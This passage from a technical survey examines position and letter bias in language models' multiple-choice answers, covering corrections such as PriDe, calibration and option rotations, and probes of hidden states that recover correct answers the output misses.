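The fourth step adds the assumption that one prior is good enough for every question, but it reduces the number of model runs. For 1,000 questions with four options each, PriDe with a 5 percent sample needs 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 runs, compared with 4,000 for cyclic averaging and 24,000 for full averaging.

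Here is how the division works on one question:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Content belief | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Product | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| Observed probability | 0.356 | 0.267 | 0.222 | 0.156 |
| Observed divided by prior | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The model outputs A and gives D the lowest probability of the four letters, although its content belief is strongest for D. Dividing by the prior makes D the top answer. In this example the examiner knows the exact prior for the question, whereas PriDe has only an average from other questions.

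### What PriDe achieved in 2023

Zheng and colleagues compared the two corrections on 20 models, nearly all of them open and now several generations old. The table shows the average change from the uncorrected answers, in percentage points. The percentage after each "PriDe" is the share of questions sampled.

| Method | Runs per question | RStd, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, MMLU |
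|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| PriDe, 40% | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| PriDe, 80% | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 | +4.1 |
| Cyclic averaging | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | +4.9 |

PriDe with the smallest sample used 15 percent more computation and achieved about two thirds of the reduction in RStd, but a much smaller share of the gain in accuracy.

Part of that small gain comes from reordering, because the sampled questions receive full cyclic averaging. On MMLU, reordering 5 percent of the questions at an average gain of 4.9 points contributes about 0.25 points to the total of 1.2. The other 95 percent, which PriDe corrected only by division, must have gained about one point on average. The 40 percent sample gives nearly the same estimate. The estimated gain from division is also about one point on ARC-Challenge, and about 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA, where cyclic averaging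 gains 7.9.

Dividing out a fixed prior therefore improved accuracy only about a fifth as much as reordering did. If the only problem were one constant offset, the two methods would have given nearly the same answers. Some of the difference may come from offsets that vary between questions, which reordering cancels but a global prior doesn't. Some may also arise because averaging several runs cancels random variation in the model's judgement that is unrelated to letters or positions. Zheng and colleagues compare cyclic averaging to combining the opinions of several experts.

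PriDe's effect varied widely between models. With the 5 percent sample, it reduced llama-30B's RStd on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6, close to the 3.2 that cyclic averaging reached. For llama-2-chat-70B, it reduced RStd only from 12.8 to 9.0, compared with 2.5 for cyclic averaging. For llama-2-70B, it worsened the imbalance, raising RStd from 4.1 to 5.7.

Zheng and colleagues also counted which answers changed. Their percentages correspond to these numbers per 1,000 MMLU questions:

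| | Changed | Wrong to wrong | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B, PriDe | 118 | 51 | 30 | 37 |
| llama-30B, cyclic | 246 | 86 | 60 | 100 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, PriDe | 40 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, cyclic | 151 | 42 | 44 | 65 |

PriDe replaced 30 of llama-30B's correct answers with wrong ones for every 37 wrong answers it corrected. Even a perfect correction would remove some answers that were right only because of letter or position bias. But the most common change was from one wrong answer to another, and in those cases PriDe can't have uncovered a correct answer hidden by the bias.

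PriDe tended to change answers in which the models were less confident than usual. Llama-30B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 0.31 on the changed questions, compared with 0.50 on all questions. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the figures were 0.46 and 0.86. The new answer had been the model's second choice in about 75 percent of the changes for llama-30B and 95 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo. Cyclic averaging also changed answers that the models had given with more confidence.

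Zheng and colleagues report that cyclic averaging also made the models much less confident. The average probability of gpt-3.5-turbo's chosen option fell from 0.86 to 0.41, which is surprising because 85 percent of its answers stayed the same. Mistakenly applying the softmax function to the four options' probabilities could explain the drop. The result of that calculation can never exceed 0.475, and the reported averages for all 20 models are below that limit. This error would not change which option ranks first, so the accuracy figures would still hold.

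A global prior is useful only if it carries over to questions outside the sample. Each model's estimated prior was stable whether the sample contained 2 percent of the questions or 20 percent. Zheng and colleagues also estimated priors on one of MMLU's four subject areas or on ARC-Challenge and applied them to the others. This still reduced the bias, though accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different, as when a prior from the humanities questions was used to correct answers on ARC-Challenge. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the subject changes.

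These results support a preference shared across subjects, but they don't show that the prior is the same for every question, because an average can be stable even when the individual values vary.

### Estimating the prior without reordering

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in 2021 to estimate the model's prior over the answer labels. Zhang and colleagues describe this family of methods as running the model on a content-free version of the prompt, reading the probability of each answer label, and dividing the label probabilities for the real question by these values. The method needs no sample of test questions and adds very few runs.

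It is hard to decide which part of a multiple-choice question to remove when estimating the prior. If the examiner hides only the question and keeps the options, the model may still identify the correct one, as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the legal questions in the previous section. The estimated prior would then include knowledge about the answer, and dividing by it would remove that knowledge from the corrected output. Replacing the options with meaningless text avoids this problem but creates a prompt unlike any in the test.

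A model's letter preference may also be much stronger on an empty prompt than on a real question. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, almost never chose B when the question was hidden. If its letter probabilities were as lopsided as its choices, dividing by them would raise B's score so much that B would be selected on very little evidence.

AnyJev normally uses another method, batch calibration, which averages the model's letter probabilities over many real inputs and treats the average as the prior. This needs no extra runs, but it assumes that the content favours every letter equally often, which is false when the answer key is uneven. Suppose A is the correct answer to 40 percent of the questions and each of the other three letters is correct for 20 percent. An excellent model with no preference for any letter would then have average probabilities close to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If it gives A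 0.6 and B 0.4 on a question where A is correct, dividing by these averages gives 1.5 and 2.0, so the method wrongly selects B.

PriDe avoids this problem because each sampled question has its correct option under every letter in turn. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Where the prior comes from | Extra runs | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | A sample of reordered questions | n − 1 for each sampled question | One prior fits every question |
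| Contextual calibration | Prompts without content | One or a few | The preference is the same with and without content |
| Batch calibration | The average over real questions | None | The content favours all letters equally often |

Zhang and colleagues divide by the prior raised to the power 0.75, which removes three quarters of the estimated offset. They chose this exponent using questions with known answers. On the two tasks with 20 options, adding this correction to the rotations raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.7 points. On a much larger test of 46,320 decisions, adding it lowered accuracy from 68.0 to 65.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 67.6 to 65.6 percent for Qwen3-32B.

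### A prior that changes from question to question

Dividing by the wrong prior can introduce an error. Suppose the model from the earlier example has no letter preference on one question, so the probabilities it gives A, B, C and D (0.40, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.13) match what it represents. Dividing them by the global prior of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 produces scores of 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. This changes the answer from A to D, the option with the lowest original probability.

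Position preferences can vary this much when the options differ in number or length. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) gave ten models a question and several written answers to it, and asked each model to pick the answer it had written. Gemini 1.0 Pro had no position preference when choosing between two answers, but strongly favoured the last when there were three or five. Claude 3 Opus preferred the last position and Llama 3 8B the first.

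Davidson and colleagues plotted results for three models, and in all three the preference grew stronger as the combined length of the two answers increased. They conclude that a single prior per model isn't enough to control for position bias. Their task was unusual because the options were whole passages of text and the question had no factual answer. Exam options are much shorter and vary less, so a global prior may do better there. But a prior from two-option questions should not be trusted on five-option ones.

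PriDe's global prior may also be too weak for hard questions, because it averages over easy and hard ones. This would happen if position preferences dominate on hard questions, as they do in the formula that Fei and colleagues fitted.

### A belief that changes with the order

PriDe and the log average both assume that the model evaluates each option the same way wherever it appears. If that is false, the average can still be computed, but it does not represent a belief the model held.

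In the two-option example, the model favoured X by 2.0 in the first order and Y by 1.0 in the second. The offset model explains this as a content score of 0.5 and a letter offset of 1.5. A language model with no letter offset could produce the same results if it scored whichever option it read first more favourably, rating X better by 2.0 when X came first and worse by 1.0 when X came second. The average would still be 0.5, but neither run would have contained an unbiased score of 0.5 that a late letter preference then overrode.

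The output alone can't distinguish these two explanations when there are only two options. With more options, some answers still change after a full set of rotations, so a simple offset doesn't fully explain the bias.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that models judge each option by comparing it with the others in the list. They changed attention in Qwen2.5-7B so that each option's tokens could not use information from the other options. With 18 options, accuracy fell to 9.2 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the ordinary rotation average. When they also gave all the options the same starting position, accuracy fell to 4.2 percent, slightly below chance. However, the model had not been trained with this restriction, and accuracy might have fallen for that reason alone.

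Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found a related effect in Laya, a small network that reads a text with a list of options and outputs one probability per option. They added more wrong options to a question and measured the log-odds between the correct option and one fixed wrong option. These log-odds rose by 0.24 to 2.07 for each doubling of the number of options, whereas they would have stayed the same if Laya scored each option independently. Laya is an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, so the effect may differ in size in models that read only from left to right.

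### When only the letter is available

Many commercial models return an answer without its probabilities, so the examiner can only count how many votes each option gets across the different orders. If the model strongly prefers one letter or position, these votes contain no information about the content. In the two-option example, the model outputs A in both orders, so each option gets one vote. On a test made up of such questions, the model would score 50 percent over the two orders, even though its content score favours the correct option every time. With four options and an offset larger than any gap in content scores, each option also gets one vote.

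Balancing the orders therefore stops a preference from unfairly raising or lowering the score, but it doesn't recover the answers the preference has hidden. Davidson and colleagues relied on the models' choices alone and showed every pair of answers in both orders. For a model with a strong preference, a score near 50 percent on such a test could mean that it can't recognise its own writing, or that the preference decided almost every choice.

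Repeated sampling can help if the model's answers vary at random. Zheng and colleagues had no access to gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities, so they drew 100 answers to each prompt and used the frequencies. This is expensive, and an option that never appears gets a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Sampling also helps little when the model gives its preferred letter nearly every time, which is when correction is most needed.

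### When the letters hold little of the probability

The scoring rule compares the option letters with one another and ignores all other tokens. Zhang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the option labels before rescaling them, and call the total the answer mass. A low answer mass means the model was about to write something else, such as the start of a sentence. The small probabilities of the letters may then be a poor guide to the answer it would eventually give.

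OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was an extreme case. Its prompt format requires a further marker before the answer begins, but the prompt used in the test ended before that marker. The answer mass was 0.000, yet the chosen letters looked plausible. Measuring accuracy might not have exposed the mistake, and averaging these scores across option orders or dividing out the prior would have produced corrections that looked equally plausible.

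Smaller failures occurred on a yes-or-no task about detecting malicious instructions, where the answer mass was 0.41 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.71 for OLMo-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues excluded results with an answer mass below 0.99. The problem seems to be rare in ordinary benchmarks, since Fei and colleagues found nearly all the probability on the answer letters.

### Uses in 2026

Researchers still use these corrections with current models, often in simplified forms. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained small models on texts that express a chosen set of values and tested them on two-option moral dilemmas. Because a model may refuse to choose, they compared the log-probabilities of the options instead of relying on a generated answer. They shuffled the options to control for position bias.

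Shuffling the options reduces bias more reliably in an average over many dilemmas than in a single answer. If each dilemma appears in one random order, a preference for A favors the risky option about as often as the safe one. But that preference still pulls every model's rate of risky choices towards 50 percent, which makes differences between models look smaller than they are. Averaging each option's log-probability over both orders would avoid this, as long as the preference adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of whichever option is labeled A.

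*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers with Claude Sonnet 5. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the system had chosen D 22 times. To correct for this, Chauhan asked each question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in one rotated order, and took the majority answer. If all three answers differed, Chauhan kept the one from the original order.

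Accuracy rose from 0.854 to 0.902 on the development questions, where two answers changed, and from 0.840 to 0.920 on the 50 test questions, where four changed. All six changes were corrections. If gains and losses were equally likely, that would happen one time in 64, but six answers are very few, and Chauhan also warns that the sample is small.

The count of 22 probably overstates the system's preference for D. After the vote, the system chose D 20 times and only four of its 50 answers were wrong, so D must have been correct at least 16 times. If the correct answers had been spread evenly across the options, D would have been correct 12 or 13 times. Four answers changed but the count for D fell by only two, so at least one of the corrections did not move an answer away from D.

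AnyJev applies the rotations on a larger scale, where the main obstacle is the number of runs. A decision with 18 options takes 18. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues stop as soon as the leading option is far enough ahead in the averaged log-probabilities. In one test, this took an average of 7.3 runs and gave the same answer as all 18 on 98.7 percent of 300 new decisions. When they chose the stopping threshold on one set of data and checked it on another, the average rose to 10.6 runs.

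The accuracy gain from the rotations depends heavily on the task. On the two tasks with 20 options, they raised average accuracy from 66.5 to 73.7 percent on one and from 60.9 to 66.8 percent on the other, and all 11 models improved on both. On a public benchmark with two to six options per question, the average change across eight models was 0.6 points (95 percent interval −0.4 to 1.8). On the test with 46,320 decisions, Qwen3-32B gained 0.6 points and Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.2.

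Khan and colleagues had similar results with Laya. Averaging over ten option orders raised its accuracy by at most 2.2 points on question types they had not trained it on, and every interval included zero. Yet the released version changed its answer to 31 percent of the questions across 24 random orders, and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

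## Reading the correct answer from hidden states

Output corrections estimate a content score from the letters a model produces, whereas a knowledge probe predicts the correct answer from the model's hidden states. If the late-bias explanation is right, the probe should identify that answer on questions the model gets wrong.

### Training the two probes

Park and colleagues run the model on each question and save the residual stream at the prompt's last token after every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, each prompt yields 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

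Each vector has two labels. The knowledge label is the correct letter in the answer key, and the prediction label is the letter the model gave. For the corn question in four orders, a model that makes one mistake would produce these labels:

| Prompt | Knowledge label | Prediction label |
|---|---|---|
| yellow under A | A | A |
| yellow under B | B | B |
| yellow under C | C | A |
| yellow under D | D | D |

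The labels differ only where the model is wrong. If a model made no mistakes, its two probes would be identical.

Both probes have the same form. For each letter i, the probe multiplies the hidden state h by a list of learned weights and adds a constant:

score of letter i = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts w and b so that the labelled letter becomes more probable. The language model doesn't change. Each layer has its own pair of probes, for a total of 64 in Llama.

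With four options, one of these probes has 16,388 parameters. Park and colleagues train it on 2,208 prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. A probe of that size could fit 2,208 prompts even if their labels were random, so high accuracy on the training data would not show that the hidden states encode the correct answer. They therefore use 1,104 other prompts to decide when to stop training and which layer to use, and a further 2,208 to measure the final accuracy.

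Each question appears in several option orders, with the correct option under each letter equally often. All orders of a question should go into the same split, because otherwise the probe could learn about a test question during training. Park and colleagues seem to have done this, since their split sizes are all multiples of eight for the four-option benchmarks and of six for the three-option ones, as they would be if each question's eight or six orders stayed together. If so, the TruthfulQA test set has only 276 different questions, and chance could shift a measured gap by several points.

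If an experimenter tried 32 layers and reported the best test score, that layer's lead would be partly due to luck. Park and colleagues use validation prompts to choose the layer with the best knowledge probe, considering only layers where the prediction probe is more than 85 percent accurate. They probably set this threshold because KAPPA, the intervention they build on the probes, uses both readouts at the same layer.

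### The size of the gap on eleven benchmarks

The table shows the accuracy of the model's own answers, how many percentage points higher the knowledge probe's accuracy was, and how often the model and the probe chose the same option.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B, output | Probe lead | Agreement | Llama 3.1 8B, output | Probe lead | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
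| BBQ-Age (stereotypes) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
| BBQ-Religion (stereotypes) | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 |
| BBH (language tasks) | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 |
| BBH (algorithmic tasks) | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
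| MMLU Social Sciences | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 |

The knowledge-prediction gap is large on questions that offer both a tempting answer and a careful one, modest on reasoning tasks, and close to zero on most tests of factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, it also appears in three other models. The probe scored higher than the model's output by 28.8 points in Mistral 7B, 22.2 in Qwen3 4B and 14.2 in Qwen3 14B.

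Accuracy alone can hide disagreement between a model's output and a probe. On GSM8K, Qwen's output and the probe have nearly the same accuracy but choose different options on 40 percent of prompts, so they must get different questions right or choose different wrong answers. Park and colleagues therefore also report how often the two agree.

Their third measure compares whole distributions. If p_M is the model's probability for an option and p_K is the knowledge probe's, then

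KLD = Σ p_M log(p_M / p_K)

summed over the options. This is the formula that CKLD applies to letter counts, used here on one question at a time. It measures differences in confidence as well as in choice. Suppose the model gives four options 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the probe gives them 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. They choose the same option, but the divergence is 0.56. If the model gives 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 and the probe gives 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, they choose different options with a divergence of only 0.01.

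The published figures also show that divergence can be higher where the output and probe agree more often. Llama's divergence is 0.23 on BBH's algorithmic tasks, where the two agree on 62.1 percent of prompts, and 0.47 on MMLU Social Sciences, where they agree on 90.5 percent. Agreement is therefore a better guide than divergence to whether the probe gives a different answer.

### Keeping position bias out of the gap

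Before training any probe, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats on the validation questions. They combined four instructions, two ways of introducing the answer, and four sets of labels (A to D, Roman numerals, digits, and the unordered letters Q, K, E and U). For each model and benchmark, they kept the format that gave the most balanced answers, to separate the knowledge-prediction gap from position bias.

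The 20-point gap on TruthfulQA was measured with prompts chosen to minimise the preference for particular options, so it is poor evidence for the late-bias explanation, in which such a preference causes the gap. Some bias may remain, since the most balanced of 32 formats may still be unbalanced, and preferences that differ between questions can cancel in the totals. But the gap varies from 0 to 29 points across benchmarks, and a leftover letter preference would not obviously produce that variation.

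Park and colleagues suspect that models rush to definite answers. If so, models should choose "undetermined" too rarely on BBQ, where it is often correct. They report that Qwen chose "undetermined" in 13 to 27 percent of cases, while probes of its hidden states chose it in 38 to 51 percent. But the accuracies they quote with these percentages match Llama's results on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age, so it is unclear which model and benchmark the percentages describe.

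### InnerThoughts reads every layer

A linear probe reads one layer, whereas InnerThoughts, a small neural network designed by Chételat and colleagues, reads the last token's state after each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, a grid of 80 by 8,192 numbers. Its first block compresses each layer's 8,192 numbers to 32. The next compresses the 80 layers to 8, which leaves 256 numbers, and the last block turns these into a probability for each option. Chételat and colleagues trained the network's roughly 264,000 weights separately for each benchmark, on 12,567 to 127,975 labelled questions, without changing the language model.

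They also tried simpler readouts and, for comparison, fine-tuned the language model with QLoRA, a cheap way of adjusting its weights. Accuracies are in percent:

| Benchmark | Model's output | Regression on letter logits | Regression on last layer's state | InnerThoughts | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 36.5 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 82.2 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 95.5 |
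| LogiQA (logic) | 64.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 89.8 |
| MMLU | 73.9 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 74.1 | 75.0 |

The regression on letter logits uses only the scores for the option letters, but it is trained on the answer key, so it can correct a fixed letter preference by subtracting any constant offset between the scores. It gained at most 1.4 points, and on AQuA it gained 0.4 points, compared with 10.8 for InnerThoughts. A fixed letter preference therefore explains little of what the hidden states added in this model. Contextual calibration, which estimates the preference from prompts without content, lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks.

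A hidden state may contain information that a probe fails to find. On MMLU, the regression on the last layer's state scored 8 points below the model's output, even though the model computes that output from the same state with a normalisation and one matrix. A better readout therefore existed, but training the regression on almost 100,000 questions did not find it.

A high score is ambiguous too. Chételat and colleagues suggest that InnerThoughts may help by learning skills that the language model lacks or has only weakly. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems that the model had to answer without writing out any steps, the gain from InnerThoughts was 89 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, which is designed to teach the model the task. InnerThoughts also helped most on the benchmarks where the model's top two options had the closest probabilities. The probabilities could be close because the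 model has a hidden correct answer or because it hasn't solved the problem.

### The query-key score reads one attention head

A third kind of readout needs almost no training. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) studies the attention step, in which many heads work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The larger the dot product of the last token's query and an earlier token's key, the more information the head copies from that earlier token.

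The query-key score of option i is

score(i) = q(last token) · k(line break after option i)

The line break is the first token after an option's full text, so its vector can summarise that option. For the corn question, the head produces four scores, one for each line break, and the option with the highest score counts as its choice. The score leaves out rotary position encoding, a rotation of queries and keys that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. With the rotation included, an option could score higher just because it is closer to the end of the prompt.

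Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Tulchinskii and colleagues measured the accuracy of each on 5 percent of a benchmark's 10,000 questions and used the best head for the rest. Because the labelled questions serve only to pick a head, this method has much less room than a trained probe to learn the subject. Without worked examples in the prompt, the accuracies of two base models (models without training to follow instructions) were as follows, in percent:

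| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, output | Best head | Llama 3.1 70B, output | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1 | 62.5 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| CosmosQA | 80.7 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | 39.2 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 85.2 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.5 | 56.1 | 18.9 | 68.7 |

In the earlier Llama 3 70B, however, the best head was slightly less accurate than the model's output on MMLU and HellaSwag.

Part of the gap may come from two extra options in every question, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. On HaluDialogue, a test built from conversations, the 70B model scored 18.9 percent, below the 25 percent that guessing among the four real options would give, so it may often have chosen one of the extra options. A head that never chose them would score higher than the model's output without carrying any more information about the question. The prompts also contained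 no instructions, and adding worked examples closed part of the gap, so some of the errors come from the unfamiliar format.

PriDe, the correction that divides out an estimated prior, also narrowed the gap. With worked examples, it answered slightly more questions correctly in two different orders than the head did, but its results were unstable across models and benchmarks. Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that selection bias is only part of the problem.

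Zeroing the output of every head that chose the correct answer more often than chance reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to nearly random. The model evidently needs these heads to answer, but the result doesn't show that later layers override a correct choice.

### Could the probe work out the answer itself?

A hidden state contains a model's conclusions, but it may also contain the information needed to work out an answer. A probe trained on labelled questions could learn to combine that information.

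In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this possibility by giving Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit sums such as 327 + 471. They trained probes at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct result. In the deep layers, several kinds of probe were more than 90 percent accurate. But both numbers are in the prompt, so a probe might extract them from the hidden state and compute the sum itself.

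To test whether probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, and these were 88 to 100 percent accurate. A probe that could add the numbers should therefore have found the sum at layer 5 too, but probes found it reliably only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes were not simply doing the arithmetic. They also doubt that the hidden state contains a clean copy of the correct result, and think the probes more likely refine partial, noisy information about it.

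The test is good but not decisive. Reading six digits with separate probes is easier than learning addition, with carrying, from the 560 sums in the training set. Deeper layers might also arrange the two numbers in a way that makes the sum easier to compute.

The same doubt applies, less obviously, to multiple-choice questions. The hidden state could record that one option sounds familiar, another fits the topic and a third is cautiously worded. The probe could then learn to weight these clues and pick the correct option, even though the model itself had not worked out which one was correct.

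Shuffling the training labels tests whether the probe is powerful enough to fit anything. The experimenter randomly reassigns the labels among the questions, trains the same probe, and measures its accuracy on new questions with their true labels. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, something in the labels or the train-test split is leaking the answers. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control tasks also use arbitrary labels to separate what a representation contains from what a probe can fit.

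In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used probes of different sizes to try to read a model's final answer before it began writing out its reasoning. Making the probe larger only helped it memorise the training data. As it grew from very small to 6.3 million weights, its accuracy on that data rose from 30.0 to 95.9 percent, while its accuracy on new questions stayed between 15.7 and 19.3 percent, where guessing would give 17.6.

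Neither shuffling nor testing on new questions settles whether a probe reads the answer from the hidden states or works it out from clues there. Shuffling removes any rule the probe could learn, and a useful rule for combining clues would work on new questions just as well as a readout would.

### Regularities of the benchmark

Some rules of this kind are specific to one benchmark. A probe trained on TruthfulQA can learn what correct options tend to look like there, since they might more often be cautious or contradict a popular belief. In BBQ, the probe can learn that "undetermined" is often right. The hidden state then only has to encode which option is cautious, because the probe learns from the answer key that cautious options are usually correct.

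This would explain why the gap is large on TruthfulQA and BBQ but nearly absent on MMLU STEM, whose questions cover 19 subjects and share few such patterns. Park and colleagues propose that models represent the careful answer but give a definite one too quickly, which would produce much the same results.

A text-only baseline would help show whether the probe relies on knowledge inside the model or on regularities in the wording. This baseline is a simple classifier trained on the words of the questions and options, with the same labels and splits as the probe but without the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, the probe's accuracy for Qwen was 80.1 percent. If the baseline reached 75 percent, most of the probe's success could be explained without knowledge inside the model, while a score of 35 percent would make wording a poor explanation. Park and colleagues compare the probe with the model's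 own answers, which leaves this question open.

Transfer to another dataset is a harder test, because a rule specific to one benchmark should fail on another. Park and colleagues used probes from one benchmark to adjust the model's answers on another and found limited transfer. In two of the better cases, agreement between the model's output and the probe rose by 4.8 points from BBH's language tasks to GSM8K and by 5.7 points from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age. The second gain may only reflect that both benchmarks reward caution. Weak transfer suggests that these probes don't detect a general signal for the correct option, though the model may represent correctness differently in different subjects.

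The arithmetic probes transferred better. After training on bare sums, they classified steps in written solutions to word problems as correct or incorrect with more than 80 percent accuracy, though these problems still involved addition.

In a more demanding test of the query-key score, Tulchinskii and colleagues also chose heads using 2,500 artificial questions that only ask which option matches a given word. They averaged the scores of the best 5 percent of heads. These heads did well on MMLU and CosmosQA but fell behind on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue. Because the word-matching questions contain no information about what correct MMLU answers look like, the heads' success on MMLU can't come from patterns in its answer key.

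### Letter frequencies and reordered options

If some letters were correct more often than others, a probe could score above chance by always giving the most common one. Park and colleagues used a balanced answer key, which rules this out.

A subtler problem is that the constants bᵢ can cancel letter bias. If the model's scores contain a fixed bonus for A, a knowledge probe trained with the answer key will learn a constant that cancels it, and the probe will be more accurate than the model's output. Letter bias would have caused a real gap, but dividing out the prior could recover everything the probe found. To see how much of the gap arises this way, an experimenter can fit a regression to the letter logits, as Chételat and colleagues did, and compare its accuracy gain with the probe's.

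Shuffling the labels can reveal whether a probe's accuracy depends on letter frequencies. Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which option a reasoning model would mention next. With shuffled labels, it scored 42.6 percent, while uniform guessing would score 33.3 percent. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters were mentioned next more often than others. Han and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion from this experiment.

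Reordering the options tests whether a readout tracks the content of the correct answer. If it does, the letter it gives should change whenever that content moves. Tulchinskii and colleagues asked each question twice, the second time with the options shuffled, and counted how often the answer was correct both times. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the head was correct on 62.5 percent of questions in the original order and on 50.7 percent in both orders. The model's output was correct on 59.1 percent and 48.6 percent. For both the head and the output, about four fifths of the answers that were correct in the original order were still correct after the shuffle.

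On MMLU, the head's choice depended on the order of the options about as much as the final answer did. If the head's choice were stable and a letter preference distorted the answer only in later layers, the output should have been much less stable than the head. HellaSwag shows that pattern, with 85 percent of the head's correct answers staying correct after the options were shuffled, compared with only 57 percent of the output's. The comparison is rough because Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head again after shuffling and may have used a different one. They also found that the query-key score can favour certain options, partly in line with the model's own bias.

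### Accuracy on the model's errors

When the model answers a question correctly, a probe that only detects which letter the model is about to output will also be correct.

A probe on a model's hidden states can predict the next word much better than the final answer. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial reasoning problems and stopped just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the name about to appear with 96.6 percent accuracy. Another, trained on the same states to predict the final answer, was 22.1 percent accurate, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. The opposite was true of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was easier to predict than the next option mentioned. When a prompt demands a letter immediately, the next word and the final answer are the same, so overall accuracy can't show which one a probe is detecting.

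The remedy is to score the probe only on the questions the model gets wrong. With four options, chance on these questions is 33 percent rather than 25, because the model's own answer is always wrong and a probe can avoid it and guess among the other three. The correct answers are also spread unevenly across the letters. If a model overuses A, few of its errors have A as the correct answer, so a probe can gain by avoiding A.

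For comparison, Han and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's own answers, and it did badly on this test. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct letter 11.5 percent of the time.

Probes find the correct answer much more often in tasks where it follows directly from the prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a prompt that assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text in between, and asked for the first word. When the model chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer found the right one 73.9 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. With twice as much filler, this fell to 39.0 percent. Probes also do well on the sums used by Sun and colleagues. The model got half of them wrong, so a probe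 that is 90 percent accurate overall must be right on at least 80 percent of the errors.

For multiple-choice benchmarks, the figures from Park and colleagues set limits. Take Qwen on TruthfulQA. Let b be the share of prompts where only the probe is right and c the share where only the output is right. The probe leads by 21.3 points, so b − c = 21.3. The two disagree on 38.2 percent of prompts, so b + c is at most 38.2. It follows that b lies between 21.3 and 29.8. The output is wrong on 41.2 percent of prompts, which means that the probe is right on 52 to 72 percent of the model's errors. The same calculation gives these ranges for other benchmarks:

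| Benchmark | Errors where the probe is right, Qwen 2.5 7B | Errors where the probe is right, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 52–72% | 45–66% |
| BBQ-Age (three options) | 55–75% | 73–87% |
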